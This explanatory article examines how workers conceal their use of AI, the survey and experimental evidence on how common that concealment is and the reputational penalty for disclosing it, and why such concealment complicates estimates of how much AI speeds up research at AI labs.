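# Hidden automation inside organizations and the visibility of AI-accelerated research

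## What hidden automation is and who hides it from whom

Hidden automation is work that software or AI does, partly or fully, without the person responsible telling those who assign, judge or pay for it. For example, an analyst might use a script to fill in the weekly spreadsheet while the boss believes the analyst still types in the numbers. The practice is older than today's AI, and for a long time it mattered mainly to the office where it happened. It matters more widely now because AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models (such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), use those models to do AI research. Policymakers deciding what these labs should report need to know how much this speeds up research, and much of the evidence comes from what researchers tell others about their own work.

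Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)*, studied people who use the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They distinguish passive non-disclosure, where users volunteer nothing but answer honestly if asked, from active concealment, where users hide their use even when asked directly. The difference matters for measuring the effects of AI, because a direct question is enough to get the truth from users who just hadn't mentioned it, but produces false data from those who are concealing it.

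### Use, share and time saved

A person can hide that they used AI at all, how much of the result the AI produced, or how much time it saved. They may disclose one of these and hide another. For example, a researcher may freely tell colleagues that an AI wrote the analysis code, since AI writes everyone's analysis code, but still let their manager believe that the analysis took a week.

Knowing that someone at an AI lab uses AI now does almost nothing to distinguish them from their colleagues. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the median member of the company's research organisation was using more than $600 of AI processing a day at its public prices.

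The AI's share of the work is more informative, and there are reasonable ways to record it. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists over sixty tasks that make up AI research and rates AI's contribution to each from 0 to 5, where 0 means AI adds nothing, 3 means it does large chunks under close human direction, and 5 means it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. But a share is hard to convert into a speed, because people may spend hours working out what to tell the AI and checking its output. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, notes that AI doing 90% of the work can be worth far less than having staff who work ten times as fast. Counting tasks has a similar weakness. In an example from Anthropic, a developer uses its model Claude to produce ten code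 changes in a day, but nine are small documentation edits and one is a critical infrastructure change.

Time saved is the most important information for measuring speedup. The speedup on a task is the time it would have taken without AI divided by the time it took with AI. Automatic records can often supply the time with AI, but the time without AI has to be estimated, and the person who did the work is usually best placed to estimate it. If that person keeps the estimate private, everyone else has to guess.

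### From self-automating programmers to "secret cyborgs"

The best-known early cases come from web forums. In 2016 an anonymous Reddit user confessed that he had done nothing at work for about six years. According to Slashdot's *The Coders Programming Themselves Out of a Job*, a condensed version of Brian Merchant's 2018 article in The Atlantic, he had automated his whole quality-assurance job at a well-known tech company within eight months of arriving, and his bosses fired him when they found out. He estimated, in a comment quoted by MEL Magazine, that he had done perhaps 50 hours of real work in the six years. He spent the rest of the time on Reddit and video games.

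A year later a programmer calling themselves Etherable asked on The Workplace, a question-and-answer site about office life, whether it was unethical not to tell their employer that they had automated their job. Quartz's *Is it unethical for me to not tell my employer* reports that the job amounted to data entry, and that Etherable's program did in about ten minutes what had taken the previous employee a month. For six months Etherable had worked one or two hours a week from home on full-time pay. They also planted a few errors in the output so that it would look handmade.

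The thousands of comments that followed did not settle the matter. The most popular answer was that employees sell results, not time, so the automation was fine but the planted errors were not. Another popular answer cited the regular lies about completed work and the hours analysts were spending checking for mistakes. A third commenter recalled a student job building web pages. The client had agreed to pay per page but was still annoyed to learn that a program had built them. Wagner, in an article for Light Reading, quotes one reply to this story: "people value effort over results."

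Telling the employer sometimes worked out well. Business Insider quotes a programmer who automated a similar data-entry job, told his employer, moved to a department that suited him better and later escaped a round of layoffs. But The Hustle's *What happens when you automate your own job?* reports that nearly all of the dozen or so self-automators who spoke to The Atlantic were afraid to tell their employers. These accounts are anecdotal and mostly anonymous, and people who keep such a secret successfully have little reason to post about it, so the cases cannot show how common the practice was. They do illustrate the arrangement that produces it, in which an employer pays for time and only the worker knows how much time the job takes.

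Etherable had to be able to program to automate work, but chatbots removed that requirement. In June 2023, Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, published *Detecting the Secret Cyborgs* on his blog, One Useful Thing. The "cyborgs" were employees who had worked out how to do parts of their jobs with AI and were telling nobody. Fortune covered the post the same day in *Wharton professor says employees are hiding A.I. use* (Mollman, 2023).

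Mollick gave several reasons for the secrecy, all of which came down to not wanting to get in trouble. Many companies had banned ChatGPT, so people used it on their own phones at work. Readers judge a text differently once they learn that an AI produced it, which removes much of the benefit of using one. And a worker who finds out how to automate 90% of a job has to wonder whether the company will fire 90% of the people who do it. Mollick's evidence came from conversations with workers at companies with bans and a Twitter poll, which he called unscientific, in which over half of generative AI users said they at least sometimes used it without telling anyone. Larger surveys came later. Burleigh (2024) reported one by Salesforce in *1 in 5 workers are 'underground' AI users*, and the figure in the title comes from that survey.

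Mollick's lasting contribution was to treat the secrecy as a loss to the organisation as well as a question of personal ethics. People at any level, with no record of technical skill, were making the useful discoveries, and neither the IT department nor a consultant could find those discoveries without their help.

### Where the information stops

When AI saves a researcher three days of work, that information has to pass from worker to manager, from team to company leadership, and from company to government and the public before it reaches a minister who wants to know how fast AI is advancing. People can withhold it at any of these steps, and their reasons differ at each one.

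Workers mostly hide AI use because they fear for their standing, workload or job. Zhang and colleagues found that the kind of task affected people's intention to hide AI use mainly by changing how they expected others to judge them. Some workers also hide it out of pride. In *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 knowledge workers and found that some saw the ability to remove every sign of AI from their work as proof of their expertise. Such workers may hide their AI use from managers without being ashamed of it.

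A manager who knows about the automation may hide it from leadership to protect the team. Mollick's worry about the 90% applies more strongly here, because a team that reports a large saving gives leadership an argument for making the team smaller. This motive is plausible, but the evidence about managers is thin. Xia and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey analysis in which top executives significantly underestimated how much their staff used generative AI, which could equally be because teams held information back or because executives never asked.

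Companies have commercial and political reasons both to publicize automation and to hide it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect companies to publish strong results on tests of research ability, because these help with marketing and recruiting, and expect weak results to go unpublished. They also note that if AI working alone outperformed teams of people and AI, publishing this could make the public fear unemployment or uncontrolled AI progress. OpenAI says that it balances openness about its research acceleration against protecting security and proprietary information. So a worker who misreports what AI did will usually understate it, while a company might be tempted to overstate or understate it, depending on whether it is thinking of customers or regulators.

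These gaps also add up, because an honest company can still publish a wrong number if it relies on what staff told their managers. Even when a company has good data, outsiders see it only if the company releases it. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* drew on what it called "previously unreported data" from inside the company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists what Anthropic and OpenAI have released so far, including measures of contributor productivity, though neither company has proposed a level at which such a measure would trigger limits.

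### Researcher uplift and research speedup

Chan and colleagues describe AI research as a cycle. Researchers come up with ideas, such as a new training technique that might make a model better at mathematics, and choose among them. They design an experiment, which largely means writing and debugging code and collecting data. They run it, sometimes across many machines that need monitoring for failures. Then they analyse the results and use them to come up with new ideas.

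AI helps with some of this work more than the rest. OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as writing and running code, with little human input) by type of research activity. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share.

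That unevenness is one reason to distinguish two quantities. *Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI raises one researcher's useful output in a given time. *Research speedup* is the factor by which AI raises the pace of a whole research programme, which also depends on compute, the computing power used to run experiments. Research speedup is normally smaller than researcher uplift.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, works through a case with real figures. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and that AI gives no help with the other half. A standard economic formula for combining two inputs (the Cobb-Douglas function) then puts researcher uplift at

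*U* = *M*^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83,

where *M* is the growth in code output and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. Eight times the code gives a little under three times the research output per person, because the thinking, writing and talking did not speed up. The figure assumes that a line of code is worth what it used to be, which is open to doubt, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the modelling. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5.

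The next step brings in compute. Kwa borrows a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher:

research speedup = *U*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *C* is the growth in compute. To isolate what AI contributes, hold compute fixed, so that *C* is 1. An uplift of 2.83 then becomes a speedup of about 1.77. To double the pace of research, uplift would have to reach about 3.5.

The exponents are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. Redwood Research uses the same central values but considers 0.3 or 0.7 for the labour exponent somewhat plausible too. At those values, the same 2.83 would give a speedup of anywhere from about 1.4 to about 2.1. Redwood Research also estimates the effect on overall AI progress, which is smaller because AI models improve partly through more training compute, and faster researchers don't increase that. It estimates that staff who did everything four times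 as fast would make research go about 2.15 times as fast and overall AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* gives lower figures, with engineers who work 1.6 times as fast making AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast. A claim that a lab's staff are "four times as productive" is therefore ambiguous unless the lab specifies which of these quantities it means.

### Five days become two

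Suppose an experiment used to take a researcher five working days and now takes two with a coding agent. The researcher works 2.5 times as fast on this task and has three days free. How much other people can learn about the speedup depends on what the researcher does next.

| The researcher... | What the manager sees | What the usage logs contain | What an outside observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
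| reports the saving | A result after two days, and the researcher's word that it once took five | Two days of heavy agent use | Nothing, unless the company publishes it |
| keeps the three days | A result after five days, as always | Two days of heavy use, then little or none | Nothing unusual |
| quietly spends them on other work | The usual result plus some extra, from someone who seems to be working hard | Agent use on a mixture of tasks, perhaps all week | At most, more code or more papers, with no clear cause |

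If the researcher keeps the three saved days for themselves, the week still yields one experiment. Uplift measured by output is exactly 1, even though the task went 2.5 times as fast. A lab that saw no acceleration would be right about its current pace but would underestimate what it could do. A bonus or a tight deadline might lead the researcher to work those days, and output would then jump without a new model.

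If the researcher spends the three saved days on other work, the week's output depends on how valuable that work is. If the experiment counts as one unit of output, an ordinary day without AI is worth 0.2. A researcher who fills the three days with more experiments at the new speed produces 2.5 units in the week. If the days go to equally valuable work where AI is no help, the total is 1.6. If they go to minor tasks worth a quarter as much, it is 1.15. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, use the term "Cadillac tasks" for one version of this problem, where AI saves a lot of time on work that adds much less value. Kwa has seen similar cases at METR, where people have had AI redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Nobody would have done that by hand, so most of the hours "saved" would never have been spent.

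Usage logs (automatic records of who asked an AI system for what, for how long and at what cost) are of limited help, because they record how long a task took with AI but not how long it would have taken without it. Someone has to estimate the second figure from the transcripts. When METR (2026) tried this for seven of its own technical staff, the estimated time savings on AI-assisted tasks ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the true uplift. Periods with little logged activity are also ambiguous, since the researcher may be idle, reading, in meetings or using a tool that the log doesn't cover. OpenAI's own measures of agent use, for example, cover most but not all usage.

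Outsiders can see even less. They can usually watch only the code that a company develops in public, and the experiment in the example would probably leave no public trace. In one public project, Epoch AI followed 41 collaborators and estimated the effort behind each day's contributions. The share of days estimated at twelve hours of effort or more rose from 7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI says this suggests uplift but isn't causal evidence, because there is no comparison with an engineer working without AI.

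Even if researchers reported their uplift honestly, the lab could not tell from those reports alone how much its research had sped up. Under Greenblatt's rule, if compute stayed the same, an uplift of 1.6 for every researcher would mean a speedup of about 1.3, and an uplift of 2.5 would mean about 1.7. The lab would also need machines to run the extra experiments. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, as use of its coding agent Codex was rising. But the company's available compute had also grown significantly since 2025, so the record alone doesn't show how much Codex contributed.

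## How many workers conceal AI use, and how reliable the surveys are

Since Mollick's informal poll in 2023, larger surveys have put the share of workers who conceal AI use between about a fifth and almost two-thirds. Much of this variation arises because the surveys asked different questions and counted answers from different groups.

### The main surveys

The largest survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Academics at Melbourne Business School led it. The survey covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, but only those with jobs could say whether they hid AI use at work. Melbourne Business School puts the number of workers at more than 32,000.

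Most of the other surveys come from companies that sell software to employers. Slack, a workplace messaging service, published *The Fall 2024 Workforce Index Shows Executives and Employees Investing in AI* (2024), and Gusto, which sells payroll and HR software, published *Is AI Coming for My Job?*. Ivanti, which sells IT software, ran the survey behind Braun (2025), *Employees are using AI at work but hiding it from their bosses*. PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT failures, ran the one in TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'*. Atlassian, which makes software for planning and tracking team projects, has also run one. WalkMe, a part of SAP that makes software to guide employees through other software, surveys workers every year, most recently for *The AI Confidence Trap* (2026). The job-search site ResumeBuilder ran the survey that Caldwell (2026) reported in *Nobody at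 work wants to admit they use AI*, an article for the HR software company Deel.

| Sponsor | Fieldwork | Sample | Question or reported behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 2024 | Over 17,000 desk workers worldwide | Would be uncomfortable admitting AI use to their manager for at least one of 11 tasks | 48% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | November 2024 to January 2025 | Over 32,000 workers, out of 48,000 people | "At your work, how often have you…" avoided revealing AI use, or presented AI content as your own | 57% |
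| Ivanti, in Braun | 2025 | Workers | Keep their AI use secret from their employer | Nearly a third |
| Gusto | June 2025 | 1,000 US workers | Have used AI at work without informing their manager | 45% |
| WalkMe | July 2025 | 1,000 US workers who use AI | Passed off AI work as their own, or hid AI use to avoid judgment (descriptions differ) | 49% |
| ResumeBuilder, in Caldwell | April 2026 | 1,000 full-time US employees; the result covers those anxious about layoffs | Never told their manager that AI was doing the work | 62.8% |
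| Atlassian | April to May 2026 | 1,006 US knowledge workers | Are open about their AI use with their manager and peers | About three in four |
| WalkMe | June 2026 | 2,037 US workers who use AI | Passed off AI-generated work as their own | 32.5% |
| PagerDuty, in TechRadar | 2026 | Office professionals | Would deliberately avoid telling managers; have shared AI-assisted work without saying so | A third; 38% |

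The sponsors have an obvious interest in the results. WalkMe's 2026 release, for example, reports that employees want guidance built into the tools they already use, which is what WalkMe sells. This is no reason to think the percentages are false, but a sponsor chooses which question to ask and which answer to put in the headline, and on this subject either choice can change the figure by tens of percentage points.

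### What the questions count

Slack's 48% measures discomfort about admitting to AI use for at least one common workplace task, rather than concealment. It includes workers who would happily admit to using AI for ten of the tasks but would be embarrassed about the eleventh. Respondents did not need to use AI to be counted. Tech Brew (2024) reported from the same survey that nearly half of US workers were uncomfortable, while only 33% had adopted AI at work, so some of the uncomfortable workers were not using it there. Others also tend to drop the "at least one" when they repeat the figure. Salesforce, which owns Slack, summarised it as 48% being uncomfortable admitting AI use "for common workplace tasks".

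The 57% from Melbourne and KPMG is about behaviour, but it includes everyone who gave an answer other than "never". Between 13% and 25% of respondents answered "rarely" to each question in that set, so a sizeable part of the 57% may be people who hardly ever hide their AI use. The 57% is also almost certainly a share of AI users. In the same set of questions, 72% admitted putting less effort into their work because of AI, which is more than the 58% of all employees in the study who intentionally used AI at work. If so, closer to a third of all employees have hidden their AI use (0.57 × 0.58 ≈ 0.33).

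Gusto's survey gives three figures for concealment. The best known is the 45% who have used AI without telling their manager. Gusto also asked how people present AI-assisted work, and counted 69% as less than fully transparent. According to Tech.co's *Gen Z Most Likely to Sneakily Use AI Without Telling the Boss*, that group includes 24% who mention AI's help without going into detail and 24% who adjust what they say to the situation. Only 19% don't mention AI at all.

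The surveys agree more closely when questions about whether workers have ever concealed AI use are separated from questions about whether they usually do. Four in five of Gusto's respondents use AI at work, so if the 45% is a share of all respondents, it corresponds to about 56% of AI users, almost the same as the Melbourne and KPMG figure. Zhang and colleagues found 62% among 180 users, in a questionnaire that mainly asked them to describe a secret use. Questions about present habits give lower figures: 19% in Gusto's survey, 20–25% in Atlassian's (which reports the share who are open about their use as both "roughly 3 in 4" and "nearly 80%"), and about a third in Ivanti's and PagerDuty's. Together, the results suggest that a little over half of AI users have concealed it at some point, and between a fifth and a third do so regularly. ResumeBuilder's 62.8% does not fit this pattern, but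 it describes people who already feared for their jobs, and the figure was even higher where layoffs had happened.

*Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of eleven teams in a software organisation, asked whether staff knew the AI policy. One option was "Yes, and follows it", but there was none for people who knew the policy and ignored it, so they could not answer honestly.

A larger gap for measuring research speedup is that the questions in the table cover only the use of AI or the authorship of the work, not whether people concealed how much time they had saved. A researcher who told everyone about their coding agent but hid the three days it saved them would count as open in Atlassian's survey.

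### Whether concealment is falling

The best evidence of a trend comes from WalkMe, because the same polling firm surveyed US workers who use AI in both 2025 and 2026. The share who admitted passing off AI work as their own fell from 48.7% to 32.5%, and the share who had pretended to know AI in a meeting fell from 45.2% to 28.3%. With samples of 1,000 and 2,037, these drops are too large to be plausibly explained by chance alone. *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, Fortune, August 2026) covered the results.

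But it is unclear whether the first question stayed the same. In 2025 SAP described the 49% as people who had "hidden their use of AI to avoid judgment". *‘AI shame’ is running rampant in the corporate sector* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes the overall figure the same way, but reports that the 62.6% of Gen Z workers had "pretended it was all their own effort". SAP's release gives 62% for Gen Z workers "hiding their use", so both probably describe the same question. Hiding a tool and claiming sole credit are different acts, though, so any change in wording between the two years could explain some of the fall.

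The population of AI users also changes as more people start using AI, and so does what they consider deceptive. WalkMe's explanation is that workers "are becoming more comfortable". A worker who is comfortable with AI may tell their manager about it, or may keep sending AI-written reports under their own name and no longer consider this deceptive. Admissions would fall in both cases, but managers would learn more only in the first.

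Concealment has probably fallen among American AI users, but it is uncertain by how much. Atlassian concluded from its 2026 survey that secrecy is declining, but a single survey can't show a change, and Slack's 2024 survey isn't a suitable baseline because it measured workers' feelings rather than their habits. PagerDuty's 2026 figures are no lower than Ivanti's from 2025. Workers still have an incentive to conceal AI use, since Atlassian's own experiment found that people who disclosed it got worse ratings for identical work.

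### Why direct questions undercount

*Social desirability bias* is the tendency of survey respondents to give answers that make them look good. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) traces it to three motives. Respondents may fear material consequences such as punishment, worry about what others will think, or not want to admit something to themselves. All three could apply to a worker who hides AI use that breaks company policy. Anonymity helps with the first two motives if respondents believe in it, but not the third. The Melbourne and KPMG survey was anonymous, but its report still warns that social desirability bias may make its figures too low.

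Bursztyn and colleagues collected studies that could check each person's answer against a record or other direct evidence of their behaviour. For behaviour that people disapprove of, false denials were far more common than false confessions. In a study of business tax evasion in Uganda, 85% of the evaders did not admit to it. Across tax evasion, social security fraud and cheating, self-reports were more than 50% below the true number.

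If false confessions are rare enough to ignore, then

reported share = true share × (1 − *d*),

where *d* is the fraction of concealers who deny it. Gusto's 45% would imply a true share of about 56% if a fifth of concealers denied it, and 75% if two-fifths did. Nobody can say which is closer, because the workplace surveys had no records to check against. Hiding a chatbot is much less serious than tax fraud, so the Ugandan figure is a poor guide to *d*. Embarrassment isn't the only source of error either. Workers who never thought of their silence as hiding anything will also answer "no", quite sincerely.

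### List experiments and randomised answers

A list experiment is one way to let people reveal a sensitive fact without stating it. Researchers randomly split respondents into two groups. One group sees a list of harmless statements, such as "I ate lunch at my desk last week", and the other sees the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I have hidden AI use from my manager". Respondents report only how many statements are true of them, so nobody can tell which ones are true unless the answer is all or none.

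The difference between the group averages estimates how common the sensitive behaviour is. If the first group averages 1.9 true statements and the second 2.3, an estimated 40% of people have hidden their AI use. As *Hidden Topics* (2026) explains, this works only if people count truthfully and the extra statement does not change how they answer the others.

This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If each group has 500 people and individual counts have a standard deviation of about 1, the 40% estimate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a direct question to the same 1,000 people. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) adds that list experiments often fail, and that they measure only groups, so a researcher cannot use the result to study which individuals hide things.

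A double list recovers some of the lost precision. Everyone completes two lists, and the sensitive statement appears on the first list for some people and on the second for the rest, so each group serves as the comparison for the other. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) used this design in July 2026 with 1,996 people on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. The sensitive statement was that they had used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study. For comparison, another 504 people answered a direct yes-or-no question. The same design would suit studies of hidden AI use at work.

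Randomised response, a survey method that dates from 1965, uses chance to protect respondents. In one version, they privately flip a coin, say "yes" if it lands heads and tell the truth if it lands tails, so a "yes" doesn't incriminate anyone. If 70% say "yes", about 50% did so because the coin landed heads. The other 20% come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 40% of people engage in the behaviour.

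Neither method is reliably better than asking directly. Bursztyn and colleagues found that the complicated instructions can confuse people or make a topic seem more sensitive. They recommend list experiments mainly when people worry about what others think. When people are protecting their self-image, they suggest asking about somebody else.

### Asking about other people

Ling, Kale and Imas took this approach in *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), with 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. They noticed that surveys of AI use in similar settings disagreed by as much as 40 percentage points, and suspected shame was the cause. They asked each student about their own AI use and then about their peers'. About 60% said they used AI themselves, compared with about 90% for their peers. In an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas said students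 most often reported using AI zero to one day a week themselves, while the median answer for others was four to five days.

If everyone answered accurately, the two sets of answers should roughly match, because the students are each other's peers. They didn't match, so the researchers asked a separate group of 98 undergraduates to explain the gap. Most pointed to shame, and some said that admitting AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the work alone. Imas thinks the true figure is close to 90%.

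Students may instead be overestimating how much others use AI. The Hechinger Report notes that students hear constant talk about ChatGPT and see it open on laptops, which can make it seem universal. Research on drinking has similarly found that students often overestimate how much their peers drink. One reason Imas gave for favouring 90% was seeing ChatGPT on students' screens while walking through the lecture room, but seeing such use could also mislead the students.

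The yes-or-no comparison has another weakness. According to The Hechinger Report, 90% of students said that the *average* student uses AI. If 60% of students use AI, then the average student is a user, and students who knew this and answered honestly would all say yes. So 90% could say yes even if only 60% use AI. The question about days per week avoids this problem and is better evidence of a real gap, though it can't show which of the two answers is wrong. The follow-up survey doesn't settle this either, because those students were guessing at other people's motives.

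People's own behaviour also affects their guesses about others. Education Week (2026) reported that about six in ten teenagers thought AI cheating happened regularly at their school, but among those who had used chatbots for schoolwork, three-quarters said their peers cheated with AI at least sometimes. This gives some support to the indirect method, since answers about others carry information about the person answering, but it also means those answers aren't neutral observations. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 47% of employees admitted using AI inappropriately and 63% had seen or heard of others doing so. Both figures can be true even if everyone answered honestly, because several people can notice the same colleague's misuse.

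The true figure for the Chicago students is probably at least 60%, with 90% as a loose upper bound. Records of actual use would narrow the range. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared people's descriptions of their AI use with chat histories they donated. Participants understated how much they asked AI subjective personal questions and overstated other uses. When one of these personal uses was among someone's top three in the records, that person had ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other uses. Poor memory may explain some of this, but it alone would not obviously make people worse at recalling the more personal uses.

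### Pretended and inflated use

Imas expects the bias to reverse in workplaces that want their staff to use AI, with employees overstating their use. There is some evidence of this. Macao News reported a survey by Howdy in which 16% of respondents sometimes pretended to use AI, and 22% felt pressure to use it where they weren't comfortable. In WalkMe's 2026 survey, 33% had pretended to be more skilled with AI than they were, and about the same share had passed off AI work as their own. Gusto found that a quarter of workers had overstated their AI skills when applying for jobs.

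The same worker may both exaggerate and downplay their AI use. Among Gen Z workers in WalkMe's 2025 survey, 28.4% exaggerated their use to some people and 13.5% downplayed it to others. An employee might claim to use AI for everything when talking to a chief executive who has just announced an AI strategy, then send a client a report without mentioning that AI helped with it. At an AI lab, where heavy use is normal, staff surveys are more likely to overstate AI use than understate it.

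Employees can also inflate automatic records of AI use. Fortune (2026) reported in April that a Meta employee had built a leaderboard to track how many tokens (the small units of text that AI models process) each of the company's more than 85,000 employees used. It showed the top 250 and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". The Decoder reported that staff used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, which is about 700 million per employee. Some left agents running for hours just to raise their numbers.

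Gergely reported in the software engineering newsletter *The Pulse* that developers at Microsoft and Salesforce, like those at Meta, were using up tokens on purpose to meet usage metrics. In May, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Amazon employees were running the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb its leaderboard. It was unclear whether a high rank at Amazon brought much more than prestige, so even weak incentives may be enough to distort the count. An agent left running to win a title can use as many tokens as one doing a real experiment, and the two can't be told apart from the total.

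## The reputational cost of admitting AI use

Most workers have a reason to play down their AI use, although leaderboards at Meta and Amazon gave staff there a reason to exaggerate it. In a series of recent experiments, people who learned that a colleague had used AI thought less of that colleague, even when the work was identical. Because of this drop, called the *evaluation penalty*, it can be sensible even for workers who have broken no rule to stay silent about using AI.

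### Why the same work earns less credit

A manager who reads a good report rarely sees the work behind it, so they have to infer the author's skill and effort from the report and whatever they know about the method. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) explain in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* that AI lowers the effort and ability a good result requires, so observers infer less of both.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all analysts are highly skilled. Without AI, a skilled analyst writes a good report 90% of the time and a less skilled one 30% of the time. A manager who sees a good report should then be 75% confident that its author is skilled (0.45 ÷ 0.60). Now suppose that AI raises the less skilled analyst's rate to 80% and leaves the skilled analyst's at 90%. The same good report should make the manager only about 53% confident (0.45 ÷ 0.85), a drop of 22 points that occurs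 even if the manager has nothing against AI.

This kind of reasoning can take away the credit for a good report, but it cannot make the author look worse than an analyst the manager knows nothing about. Observers may rate the author below that unknown analyst if they think lazier people choose AI, or that AI users waste the hours they save. Reif has suggested that assumptions about the saved time may be part of the explanation.

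Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust in organisations, emphasise legitimacy instead. They argue that people distrust AI users for departing from the accepted way of doing the job. Their follow-up study, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), found that disclosure made the work seem less typical, then less committed and less authentic, and that trust fell as a result. If this explanation is right, the penalty should fade as the custom changes, whereas a penalty based on inferences about skill should shrink when observers have other evidence of skill.

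### Experiments on opinions

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people. In the first, as described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), 497 people imagined doing a work task with either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected others to find them lazier, more replaceable and less competent, and were less willing to disclose the tool.

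The second experiment tested whether those fears were justified. The researchers gave 1,215 people short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from another source, or no help. Participants judged the AI users lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than both other groups. Asking a colleague also reduces the effort and skill a task requires, so receiving help does not by itself explain the harsher judgment of AI users. The 384 versions of the description varied the employee's age, gender and occupation, and none of these changed the result.

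In the third experiment, 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who never used AI tended to hire candidates who didn't use it either, while managers who used it often tended to prefer the daily users. The managers may have been inferring skill, if the two groups disagree about what AI is good for, or they may simply have preferred people like themselves.

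*The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) found that engineers rated a fellow engineer as less competent when they thought the engineer had used AI. The researchers asked 1,026 engineers to assess the same piece of Python code, which they attributed to either a man or a woman, working with or without AI. According to *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025), reviewers who thought the engineer had used AI gave an average competence rating of 6.18 on an 11-point scale, compared with 6.80 otherwise, a drop of 9%, or 0.31 standard deviations. Their ratings of the code itself differed by only 0.12 points, which could easily be chance.

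Women lost 0.83 points for using AI and men lost 0.41. Acar and colleagues also say in their summary that the penalty was more severe for older workers, but according to Çıtak, the experiment varied only AI use and gender. The age difference came from a separate survey of 919 engineers, who rated their agreement that a manager would think less of their coding ability after learning they used AI. Older engineers (32 and over) averaged 1.96 on a seven-point scale, and younger ones averaged 1.77. Both averages are near the bottom of the scale, so most engineers didn't expect much of a penalty. Among the few who did, 33% had adopted the company's AI assistant, compared with 61% of those who expected almost none.

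*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, that measured trust rather than competence. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor graded with AI, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it. Saying that AI had only proofread the text, or that a human had checked the output, did not prevent the loss of trust, and it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

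Trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed the AI use. This gives workers some reason to disclose it themselves, but only if exposure is likely. Suppose disclosure does *D* damage to a worker's reputation, exposure does *E*, and the chance of exposure is *q*. Hiding then does *qE* damage on average, which is less than disclosure does whenever *q* is below *D*/*E*. If exposure were one and a half times as harmful as disclosure, a worker who cared only about reputation would hide unless the chance of exposure was above two-thirds.

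In the spring of 2026, Atlassian showed 961 US knowledge workers an email summarising a business proposal, with a short note from the colleague who wrote it. Some notes did not mention AI, and the others disclosed its use with varying detail and motives. Disclosure made participants 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project. Atlassian's headline is that participants rated the colleague "10x lazier", but it omits the underlying percentages, so it could mean a rise from 2% to 20% or from 6% to 60%.

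The differences between the notes are more informative for measuring speedup, because estimates of speedup depend on people mentioning the time they saved, and this was the less flattering way to describe using AI. When the colleague said that AI "saved me time", 43% of participants would recommend them, compared with 51% when the colleague said it had helped to support the team and the client. Ratings of effort were 45% and 56%, respectively.

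### A field experiment on visible reliance

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) tested whether the fear of being judged changes how people do paid work, rather than asking for opinions about an imaginary colleague. In July 2025 Almog hired 450 US freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to sort blurred photographs into 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. For each of 50 images, workers first chose a category alone and then saw the recommendation of an AI that they knew was right 85% of the time. If the two differed, they could keep their first answer or switch to the AI's. The job paid $10, and scores from a human resources (HR) specialist would guide which 30% of workers were offered the chance to repeat it for $20.

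Almog randomly varied what the specialist would see about each worker, and told the workers. For a third of them, the specialist would see only their final accuracy. For the rest, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to favour whoever seemed likely to be most accurate in another session of the same task with the same AI. Under those instructions, it shouldn't have mattered whether a correct answer came from the worker or the AI.

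| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when worker and AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
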